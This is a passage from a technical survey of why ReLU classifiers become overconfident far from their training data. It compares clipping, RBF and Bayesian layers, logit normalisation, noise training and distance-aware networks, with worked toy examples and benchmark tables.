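where the sum covers all classes except k. If activations can lie anywhere between −c and c, the absolute value |Wₖᵢ − Wⱼᵢ| replaces the positive part.

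In the toy network with h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x) and logits 2h₁ and 2h₂, a cap of 1 gives M₁₂ = 2, so the confidence in class 1 is at most 0.881. The network reaches this value at x = 1 and keeps it for every larger x. At x = 5, for example, the cap lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.881. But the confidence never falls towards 0.5 as x grows, which would be sensible for an input that resembles neither class.

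A lower cap would bring the bound closer to 0.5. To keep the toy network's confidence below 0.6 everywhere, c has to be about 0.2. Confidence then also stays below 0.6 at x = 1, in the middle of the training data, because the bound doesn't depend on whether an input is familiar.

Temperature scaling has the same drawback, but a cap makes it more reliable. Without a cap, dividing the toy network's logits by 10 only delays the rise in confidence. With a cap of 1, the lead can't exceed 0.2 after the division, so confidence is at most 0.55 for every x, including familiar inputs.

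The bound also weakens as more units contribute. Suppose the toy network has 20 copies of each hidden unit, each with a weight of 0.5 instead of 2. The individual weights are smaller, but M₁₂ is now 20 × 0.5 = 10, and the bound rises to 0.99995, so the cap excludes almost no confidence values.

The units in this network are identical copies, so they are all active together, and the network is just as confident on familiar inputs near x = 1. In a real layer, the units respond to different things. If a typical familiar picture fully activated only four of the 20 units that support its class, its lead would be 2 and its confidence 0.881. An unfamiliar picture that fully activated all 20 would have a confidence of 0.99995, even though no activation exceeded the cap.

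In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 penultimate units and a thousand classes, capping activations at 1 guarantees almost nothing about confidence, even when the output layer is untrained and its weights are random. A common default draws the initial weights uniformly between −1/√2048 and 1/√2048, or about ±0.022. About half of a class's weights are then positive, with a mean of 0.011. Setting the corresponding 1,024 activations to 1 and all others to 0 raises the class's logit to about 11.3 while the other logits stay close to zero, which gives a confidence of about 98.7%.

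This calculation doesn't show that any real image ever produces such a vector. With the cap at the 90th percentile, only about a tenth of the activations on familiar images reach it, and it would be a strange coincidence if half of an image's activations reached it in exactly the right units. The low confidence seen in practice with clipping therefore comes almost entirely from the vectors that real inputs produce, rather than from the bound, and those vectors have to be measured.

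The bound on a class's softmax probability can be higher than any activations within the cap can produce, because the activations that maximise the class's lead over another class may not maximise its lead over a third. For a given network, a standard optimiser can reliably find the exact maximum over all activation vectors the cap allows, because the logarithm of the softmax probability is a concave function of the activations. This maximum is still an upper limit for real inputs, since the earlier layers may be unable to produce the vector that attains it.

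### Where a clipped network settles

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues relies on a lemma that every ray from the origin eventually stays in one region where the unclipped network is affine. The lemma also helps describe a clipped network far from the data. In that final region, each penultimate unit is either off, with a value of 0, or on, with a value before clipping of sα + t, where s and t are constants and α increases along the ray. The slope s can't be negative for a unit that is on, because the unit would eventually switch off and the ray would leave the region. If s is positive, the activation eventually exceeds the cap c and is clipped to c from then on. If s is zero, the activation stays at t, or at c if t is greater than c.

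Every clipped activation therefore stays at a constant between 0 and c beyond some finite α, so the logits and the confidence stop changing too.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, along any direction, the output of a fully connected network with tanh units, whose values lie between −1 and 1, tends to a constant vector that depends on the direction, while the output of a ReLU network becomes linear. Clipping the last hidden layer of a ReLU network is therefore enough to make its output tend to a constant along each direction far from the data, instead of becoming linear.

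The level at which confidence settles depends on which units reach the cap. The four-unit network from the worked example for ReAct illustrates the range. It has output weights (2, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) and a cap of 1, and its ID input had a confidence of 0.957 and an energy score of 3.54.

| Units at the cap, others at 0 | Logits | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 |
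| 3 and 4 | (1, 3) | 0.881 | 3.13 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | (3, 3) | 0.5 | 3.69 |
| 1 and 2 | (4, 0) | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| All four | (5, 3) | 0.881 | 5.13 |

However distant an input is, it gets higher confidence than the ID input if it drives units 1 and 2 to the cap. By energy score, three of the five patterns look more familiar than the ID input, including one for which the softmax gives the classes equal probability. The training objective does not determine which pattern a distant input produces.

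Whether a cap cures overconfidence depends on how the term is defined. Azizmalayeri and colleagues define it as confidence that increases as inputs move away from the in-distribution data. By that definition, a cap removes the problem once the activations stop changing. If overconfidence instead means unjustified high confidence, a model with a constant confidence of 0.881 at x = 5 and x = 5,000 is still overconfident.

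The same limit applies to a detector. Suppose the classes in the toy network have normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, and all OOD inputs lie at x = 5. Without clipping, almost every familiar input has lower confidence than the OOD inputs, so AUROC is about 0%. With a cap of 1, the 52% of familiar inputs above 1 or below −1 tie with the OOD inputs, and the rest still score lower. If a tie counts as half a win, AUROC rises to 26%, which is still worse than guessing.

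Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured something similar on tabular data when they multiplied one variable by increasing factors. The table gives the AUROC of a tabular ResNet trained on hospital records (eICU) or on measurements from eye images (Diabetics).

| Data and score | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, energy | 46.4% | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| eICU, ReAct | 61.6% | 71.8% | 76.1% |
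| Diabetics, energy | 35.1% | 23.0% | 18.5% |
| Diabetics, ReAct | 44.3% | 43.4% | 42.8% |

Without a cap, detection gets worse as the inputs become more extreme. ReAct stops this decline on both datasets but makes the detector useful only on eICU. On Diabetics, detection stays almost constant, as expected once the activations have settled, but it is below chance. On eICU, it improves with the factor, perhaps because more records reach their final pattern at higher factors and these patterns happen to have low scores.

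### Bounded and unbounded inputs

For images, the theorem's confidence bound holds even without clipping, with each unit's largest activation over all possible images in place of c. This maximum exists because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a ReLU network is continuous.

For images, a cap only lowers an existing bound on confidence. If the toy network's input could only range from −5 to 5, its confidence would be at most 0.99995 without clipping and 0.881 with it. The bound without clipping is so close to 1 that it hardly matters.

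Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed in experiments on images that we can infer little about closer inputs from the result for distant ones. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and compared the energy score with ReAct on three kinds of OOD input.

| OOD inputs | Energy AUROC | ReAct AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, scaled by a factor of 10 | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Other image datasets | 90.4% | 81.8% |

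ReAct does well on the scaled inputs, which resemble the case in the theorem. An algorithm made the adversarial images by changing pixel values slightly, by at most 0.125, to maximise the network's classification loss. The detector rates almost all of them as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images, with or without the cap. The algorithm didn't target the clipped score, so an attacker who knew about the cap could probably do better. On ordinary pictures from other datasets, the cap makes detection worse.

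Tabular data are different because many variables have no natural maximum. A wrong unit, for example, can multiply a laboratory value by a thousand. An unclipped network's confidence can then come arbitrarily close to 1, and a cap prevents this.

An even simpler safeguard against such errors is to limit each variable to the range seen in training. In the toy network, limiting x to between −1 and 1 has the same effect as capping the activations at 1. Better still, the system can flag any record with a value outside the training range, since such a value is a sign that something is wrong. Neither measure helps with a record whose values are each normal but form an unusual combination. A cap on the activations may help with some of these records, because a combination of normal values can still produce an unusually large activation.

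### Bounded units during training

ReLU6 also caps activations. It computes min(max(0, z), 6), which is the clipping rule with c = 6, but the network uses it from the start of training and usually in many layers. Sun and colleagues mention ReLU6 as an earlier use of the same operation, intended to help networks learn sparse features, and present their own contribution as showing that a cap helps with OOD data.

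A cap added after training lowers leads because the network learned its weights without it. If the cap is present during training, the weights can adapt to it. For example, if the toy network trained with a cap of 1 and its loss favoured greater certainty, the weights could grow from 2 to 5, which would raise the bound on its confidence from 0.881 to 0.993. A cap therefore restricts confidence only if something else, such as weight decay, restricts the output weights.

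The value of the cap matters too. With the same weights and no biases, a cap of 6 allows a lead six times as large as a cap of 1 does. In the original toy network, the lead can then reach 12, which gives a confidence of 0.999994.

Sun and colleagues' experiments with MobileNet-v2 indirectly test whether a network trained with capped activations benefits from a lower cap. The standard MobileNet-v2 uses ReLU6, including in its last convolutional layer, so its penultimate activations can't exceed 6. With the energy score, it detected OOD inputs slightly worse than the ResNet-50, which has no such limit. Adding ReAct, which imposes a lower cap, reduced MobileNet-v2's average FPR95 by 17 points.

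This doesn't show that ReLU6 has no effect, because the two networks differ in much more than their activation function. The penultimate activations in MobileNet-v2 may also have rarely reached the limit of 6, because each one is an average over a grid of image regions and reaches 6 only if every region does. A controlled test would train the same network twice, once with ReLU and once with ReLU6.

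*DAVIS* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It replaces ReLU in a ResNet-18 with tanh, which is bounded, or with SiLU or GELU, which have no upper limit, and tests the networks on the CIFAR benchmarks. Standard OOD detectors perform worse with these functions. The paper's explanation is that ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, which pruning methods such as ASH rely on, while the other three functions produce few zeros. Boundedness alone can't explain the decline, since it also occurs with SiLU and GELU. But the tanh result shows that a bounded activation function doesn't by itself make the usual detectors work better.

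Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh in their networks for synthetic two-class data and examined predictions up to a distance of 1,000 from the origin. Most of the training data lay within 20 or 30. Far from the data, the estimated probabilities settled around 0.8 instead of 1, as one would expect from bounded units. This is an improvement, but 0.8 is still well above 0.5, which would mean complete uncertainty between the two classes.

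The level also varied widely with the direction in which the inputs moved away, so Grefsrud and colleagues consider the estimates unreliable for practical use. On one of their two datasets, disagreement within an ensemble of tanh networks rose with distance if there were at least 1,000 training examples, but on the other it showed no clear increase. Bounded units removed the certainty that ReLU networks show far from the training data, but they did not reliably make the networks uncertain there.

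Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, also limits activations. For each input, it rescales the values in a layer to mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of m such values add up to m, so none of them can exceed √m, however extreme the input. A network with fixed weights therefore has bounded output if every path through it includes this step.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a stronger result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. If the network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere, its expected output over random initialisations stays below a limit that depends only on the architecture and the training data. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets.

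The published formula for the limit can't be right. It grows with the square root of the largest training target, but doubling all the targets doubles the network's expected output. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, because a standard argument for the same kind of model gives a finite limit that grows in proportion to the targets.

The theorem depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some networks with layer normalisation can produce arbitrarily large outputs if any weights that best fit the training data are allowed. The same is true of networks with a cap, because the cap bounds each network's outputs but the bound grows with the output weights.

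In their experiments, small ReLU networks learned a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola from limited ranges of x. Outside the training range, the ordinary networks' predictions continued in straight lines, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off, wherever the normalisation was placed. These are regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number, so they don't measure classification confidence. In a classifier, levelling off would mean that the logits settle at constant values, which may still give high confidence, as with a cap.

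## Other changes to the network and its training

Clipping the penultimate-layer activations keeps a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1, but far from the training data the confidence can still take any value that the output weights allow. An input that resembles none of the classes should get equal probability for each class, and some other network designs provably achieve this far from the data.

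### Units that respond only near stored examples

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit stores one training example and responds less the further an input lies from it. The logit of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where xₗ is a stored example, aₖₗ is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly the responses fade. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a distance beyond which the confidence must be nearly uniform. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored example, K the number of classes, and A the largest value of Σₗ|aₖₗ − aⱼₗ| over all pairs of classes k and j. If

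r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. The proof is short. No unit's response exceeds exp(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than A exp(−γr²), and the condition on r makes this too small to move any probability by more than ε.

Suppose an RBF version of the toy network has γ = 1 and stores the examples 1 and −1, each with a weight of 4 for its own class and 0 for the other. Its confidence is 0.98 at x = 1, 0.81 at x = 2 and 0.52 at x = 3. Here A = 8, so the theorem guarantees probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 for every input more than 2.45 away from both examples. The clipped toy network has a confidence of 0.881 on all of these inputs.

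RBF networks are hard to substitute for deep classifiers because the theorem uses distances between raw inputs. For photographs, these are distances between pixel values, which can change a lot when a truck moves a few pixels to the side. A new picture of a truck may therefore be far from every stored truck, and the network would give it low confidence too. Convolutional networks classify well partly because their layers discard such differences. The amount of computation also grows with the training set. Comparing one picture of the usual size with all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 190 billion multiplications, nearly fifty times as many as a ResNet-50 uses.

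Hein and colleagues describe proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as an important open problem. An RBF layer can go on top of a deep network, but the guarantee then applies to distances between penultimate vectors, and the earlier layers may map an input far from the training data close to a familiar one.

### Uncertainty about the output weights

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, although many other values would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the softmax probabilities over it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that, for two classes, a Bayesian treatment of the output layer alone keeps confidence below 1 far from the data.

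Their experiments use a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. It is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit and narrow where the fit quickly gets worse. With two classes, the lead of one class over the other is w·h(x), with mean μ·h and variance hᵀΣh, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the weights. The averaged confidence is then approximately

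1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), with z = μ·h / √(1 + (π/8)hᵀΣh)

As the factor α multiplying the input grows, the numerator and the square root both grow at most linearly, so |z| stays bounded. Theorem 2.4 limits it to ‖μ‖/√((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

Far from the data, almost every draw of the weights still gives a confidence near 1, so the averaged confidence approaches the share of draws that favour the leading class. If the toy network's weight for its lead has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this share is 97.7% (the approximation gives 96%). Confidence therefore stays below 1, as the theorem guarantees, but its limit can be very close to 1 if the weights have little uncertainty.

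*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), by the same three researchers, lowers the limit to uniform confidence. In the original network, the mean of the logits grows with α and their variance only with α², so the ratio z settles at a constant. The researchers add a random term to each logit, with mean zero and a variance that grows with α³, which makes z shrink towards zero. Infinitely many extra ReLU units with random weights, placed at regular intervals, would produce such a term, because more of them switch on as the input moves away from the data. Each draw is still confident far from the data, but in an almost random class. Theorem 4 states that confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, given two standard approximations for the averaging.

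For the toy network, the added variance can be 0.1x³. The confidences are then as follows.

| x | Single weights | Bayesian output layer | With infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | >0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 100 | >0.99 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | >0.99 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

Even with the extension, the network is more confident at x = 5 than at x = 1. The theorem describes confidence only in the limit, and how soon confidence falls depends on the added variance. This variance is a sum over all input variables, so one extreme value, such as a blood pressure entered with an extra zero, is enough to raise it.

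### What the Bayesian methods achieve on pictures

In the first paper, the Bayesian output layer lowered a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on images of house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%. It also lowered mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images from 97.1% to 92.8%. AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. On noise images multiplied by 2,000, mean confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%.

A limit below 1 can be weak. On the scaled noise, the MNIST network's mean confidence was still 99.9%, and AUROC was 9.6%. The theorem doesn't cover this ten-class case, but Kristiadi and colleagues reduced the confidence to 55.6% by treating all layers as uncertain. Doing so slows prediction considerably. On CIFAR-10, predicting the whole test set took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with the Bayesian output layer and 151 seconds with all layers treated as uncertain. Fitting the Bayesian output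 layer took another 23 seconds but required no retraining.

In the two-class approximation, the decision boundary doesn't move, so accuracy stays the same. But confidence on familiar inputs can fall, because increasing the prior variance of the weights lowers confidence everywhere. Kristiadi and colleagues chose this setting using both familiar images and noise.

The infinite-feature extension has little effect near the data if it uses only the raw input, so the second paper also applies it to the hidden layers. This version turns the excess in large activations into uncertainty, much as CEA turns it into a penalty, whereas ReAct discards it. The added variance grows with the cube of an activation's distance from its usual value, so an activation ten standard deviations away adds a thousand times as much variance as one that is one standard deviation away.

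The next table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets for each training set.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Bayesian output layer | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With extension, tuned on ID data | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With extension, tuned on ID data and noise | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

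The extension helps a lot on MNIST and modestly elsewhere. Tuning it with noise images further improves detection but slightly worsens calibration on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that OOD images often lie close to the training data, so one setting per layer can't give OOD images high variance while keeping variance low on the training data.

### Fixing the length of the logits during training

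Another approach changes the training loss. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can reduce the usual loss further just by making all the logits larger. Doubling the logits (4, 1, 0) leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability from 0.936 to 0.997. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, remove this incentive. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector f by its own length ‖f‖ and by a constant τ before the loss:

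loss = −log [exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/(τ‖f‖))]

where y is the correct class. The network can then lower the loss only by changing the direction of f. The constant has to be small. With τ = 1 and ten classes, the training probability of the correct class could never exceed 24%, and Wei and colleagues use 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

After training, the softmax uses the original logits, whose length now helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With the usual loss on CIFAR-10, the average length was 12.8 for familiar images and 10.9 for house numbers. LogitNorm reduced these averages to 1.48 and 0.49. A penalty on long logit vectors reduced them to 1.90 and 1.74, but this barely separated the two groups, and detection got worse.

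LogitNorm lowered the average FPR95 of softmax confidence over six OOD sets from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by 54 points on LSUN-Crop, a set of cropped scene photographs, but by less than one point on Places365, another scenery set. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points for three architectures trained on CIFAR-10.

Ten logits with a length of 1.48 can produce at most 35% confidence, whatever their direction, and a length of 0.49 allows at most 16%. The network's confidence on familiar images is therefore far too low. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 67%, against 3.2% with the usual loss. Temperature scaling reduced the 67% to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% it achieved with the usual loss. But it does this by enlarging all logits, including those of OOD inputs. Multiplying them by 5, for example, would raise the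 two limits to 99.6% and 60%. LogitNorm reduces overconfidence on OOD inputs, but the low raw confidences exaggerate the reduction.

### Fixing the length of the penultimate vector

*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) normalises one layer earlier. It scales each penultimate vector to the same length during training and when choosing a class, but not when computing the OOD score. On CIFAR-10, the average length before scaling was 0.90 for familiar images and 0.15 for OOD images, compared with 6.16 and 5.43 after ordinary training. Nearly all of the benefit depends on keeping this difference in length. Normalising the vectors for scoring as well raised FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%.

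With a ResNet-18, the three kinds of training gave the following FPR95, averaged over the OOD sets.

| Data and score | Ordinary | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax confidence | 53.4% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 37.7% | 37.0% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100, softmax confidence | 78.9% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 77.6% | 72.6% | 66.6% |

LogitNorm raised the energy score's average FPR95 from 34.5% to 55.3% across three architectures on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues had found that LogitNorm improved the score, but they divided the logits by 0.1 before computing the energy. The division probably matters because, when logits are very small, the energy score depends mostly on their average and hardly on the largest one.

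Clipping has almost no benefit on a network trained with T2FNorm. ReAct had an FPR95 of 41.6% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 18.5% on the one trained with T2FNorm, where the energy score without clipping had an FPR95 of 17.9%. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, the effect of T2FNorm on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.60 points to a gain of 0.21. LogitNorm lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 1.17 points in the same tests.

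Later benchmark results are less favorable. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares the AUROC of both methods with that of an ordinary network on ImageNet-200.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| Clipped energy | 81.9% | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| LogitNorm | 82.7% | 93.0% | 86.0% |
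| T2FNorm | 83.0% | 93.6% | 86.9% |

Both training methods beat clipping by only about one point, and neither beats plain softmax confidence on near-OOD data. *RankOOD* (2025) lists what appear to be FPR95 values for the same OOD sets. LogitNorm does better than softmax confidence on far-OOD data (26.1% against 35.4%) but slightly worse on near-OOD data (56.5% against 54.8%). Both papers seem to take their LogitNorm figures from OpenOOD, so the figures are not independent evidence.

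Theorem 3.1 applies to both methods, because the OOD score comes from an ordinary ReLU network without normalisation. Both methods also score inputs with longer vectors as more familiar, which should make them especially unreliable far from the data, where the logits generally grow.

### Training on noise

One can also train the network directly to be unsure about inputs that belong to no class. Hein and colleagues do this with noise images, half of them made by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform random values, all of them then blurred. The simpler of their two methods, CEDA, adds the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise to the usual loss. The other, ACET, first looks for the worst case near each noise image Z:

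loss = usual loss + λ · mean over Z of [max over u of log confidence(u)]

where u ranges over all images that differ from Z by at most 0.3 in every pixel value. The network can't compute this inner maximum exactly, so ACET approximates it by changing the noise image in 40 small steps, each in the direction that raises confidence. Training then lowers the confidence on the resulting image. With λ = 1, every training image comes with one noise image, and the 40 steps each need a forward and a backward pass, so training costs many times more than usual. Prediction costs nothing extra.

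The table gives the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network after each kind of training.

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

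ACET works on the altered noise where CEDA fails, so the inner maximisation matters there. On one dataset, test error was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with ACET. On the other three, it changed by less than 0.3 points.

Noise training also lowers confidence on house numbers, which were not in the network's training data, but not on CIFAR-100 or classrooms. It apparently makes the network less confident on some kinds of unfamiliar image, but not on objects from other classes. The benefit was larger for a network trained on house numbers, whose mean confidence on classrooms fell from 72.2% to 14.8%.

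ACET only postpones the rise in confidence along a ray. Noise had to grow by a median factor of 45.3 before the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1, but for CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. ACET works better on bounded images. After Hein and colleagues set the scaled pixel values back to the valid range, 3.4% of the images kept a confidence above 95% on the CIFAR-10 network, down from 99.9%, and half did on the SVHN network.

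### When two inputs have the same features

Suppose the toy network receives a second input variable y that is always 0 in training and does not affect its hidden units. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) then have the same penultimate vector. Clipping gives both the same score, and so do scaling, pruning, a Bayesian output layer and an RBF layer on the features. In general, no function of the penultimate vector can separate a familiar input from an unfamiliar one if the earlier layers map both to the same vector.

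Partial overlap also limits detection. If the vectors of 30% of the OOD inputs follow the same distribution as those of familiar inputs, a score computed from h can't tell these OOD inputs from familiar ones better than chance. Even with perfect detection of the other 70%, AUROC can't exceed 85%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs also accepts 95% of that 30%, so FPR95 is at least 28.5%.

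Some different images must produce exactly the same penultimate-layer activations. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 activations, so within each region where the network is affine, an image can change in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing the activation vector h. Most of these changes may be noise, so this doesn't show that a real OOD photograph shares its vector with an in-distribution one. But training doesn't penalize such overlap, because only differences that help to tell the known classes apart reduce the loss.

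*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes *feature collapse* as mapping OOD inputs to in-distribution representations. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty from a single pass through a network. Changing the loss doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of feature collapse in LogitNorm, which modifies the training loss, and proposes a further modification to overcome them.

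The limit doesn't apply to methods that also use the input or earlier layers. For instance, the infinite-feature extension adds variance for the extreme value of y in the example because it uses the raw input. ACET can avoid the problem by changing what the earlier layers compute.

### Networks that preserve distances

Distance-aware designs try to stop the earlier layers from merging inputs. The best known is SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). It limits how strongly each hidden layer can stretch differences between inputs, and it replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training vectors. A follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022),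 argues that a classifier should consider both this distance and the distance to the decision boundary, which ordinary confidence reflects.

The first change relies on residual blocks, the standard building blocks of a ResNet, which compute x + g(x). Suppose g never makes the distance between two inputs larger than a times what it was, with a below 1. The difference in g can then cancel at most a fraction a of the difference in x, so the block's outputs keep at least 1 − a of the original distance. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the result for m such blocks in a row:

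(1 − a)ᵐ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)ᵐ‖x − x′‖

Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector by dividing the matrix by an estimate of its maximum stretch. In a residual network, this helps to bound the distance between two inputs' hidden representations from below and above, relative to the distance between the inputs. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same representation. The upper bound limits how strongly the network reacts to small changes in the input, as *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) explains in applying SNGP to microscope slides.

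The lower bound is weak in a deep network. With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two inputs can shrink to about a thousandth of its original value or grow 58-fold. The inequality also requires each block's output to have as many values as its input. It can't hold for all images in a network that compresses 3,072 pixel values into 512 activations, for the reason given above. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* also tries appending the raw input to the feature vector. This guarantees that distances never shrink, but it brings back the reliance on pixel distances that makes RBF networks impractical for photographs.

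An upper bound on how much a layer can stretch distances doesn't prevent collapse, because a layer that maps every input to the same vector also satisfies the bound. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds a normalised Bayesian output stage to vision transformers. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces only the upper bound, and only in that stage. The method therefore can't undo a collapse in the transformer.

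SNGP needs only one pass per input and a small computation for the variance, whereas an ensemble needs one pass per member. Unlike clipping, though, SNGP can't be added to an existing classifier without retraining, which includes an extra normalisation step for each batch.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the Gaussian process isn't enough without the change to the hidden layers. Kristiadi and colleagues tested deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on ordinary learned features. For CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC on scaled noise from 2.8% to 90.3%, but on house numbers it lowered AUROC from 78.8% to 63.1% and raised mean confidence from 53.5% to 72.7%. Feature collapse would explain why the method works for extreme inputs and fails for ordinary pictures, although the two networks were also trained differently.

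*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares deep kernel learning with a variant of SNGP on problems where the true uncertainty is known. The correlation between estimated and true uncertainty was 0.65 for the SNGP variant and 0.38 for deep kernel learning. This favours SNGP, but the two methods also have different output layers, and spectral normalisation regularises the network, which could improve the estimates even if it preserved no distances. To measure how well a network preserves distances, the paper takes random pairs of inputs, keeps the closest quarter, and correlates the ranking of their distances before and after the hidden layers.

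Even if a network preserved the distances between inputs perfectly, those distances might not reflect differences in meaning. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* assumes a distance under which any two separate inputs differ in meaning, but spectral normalisation works with ordinary distances between input values. By that measure, a photograph of an unknown plant may be closer to a photograph of a known plant than two photographs of the same known plant are to each other.
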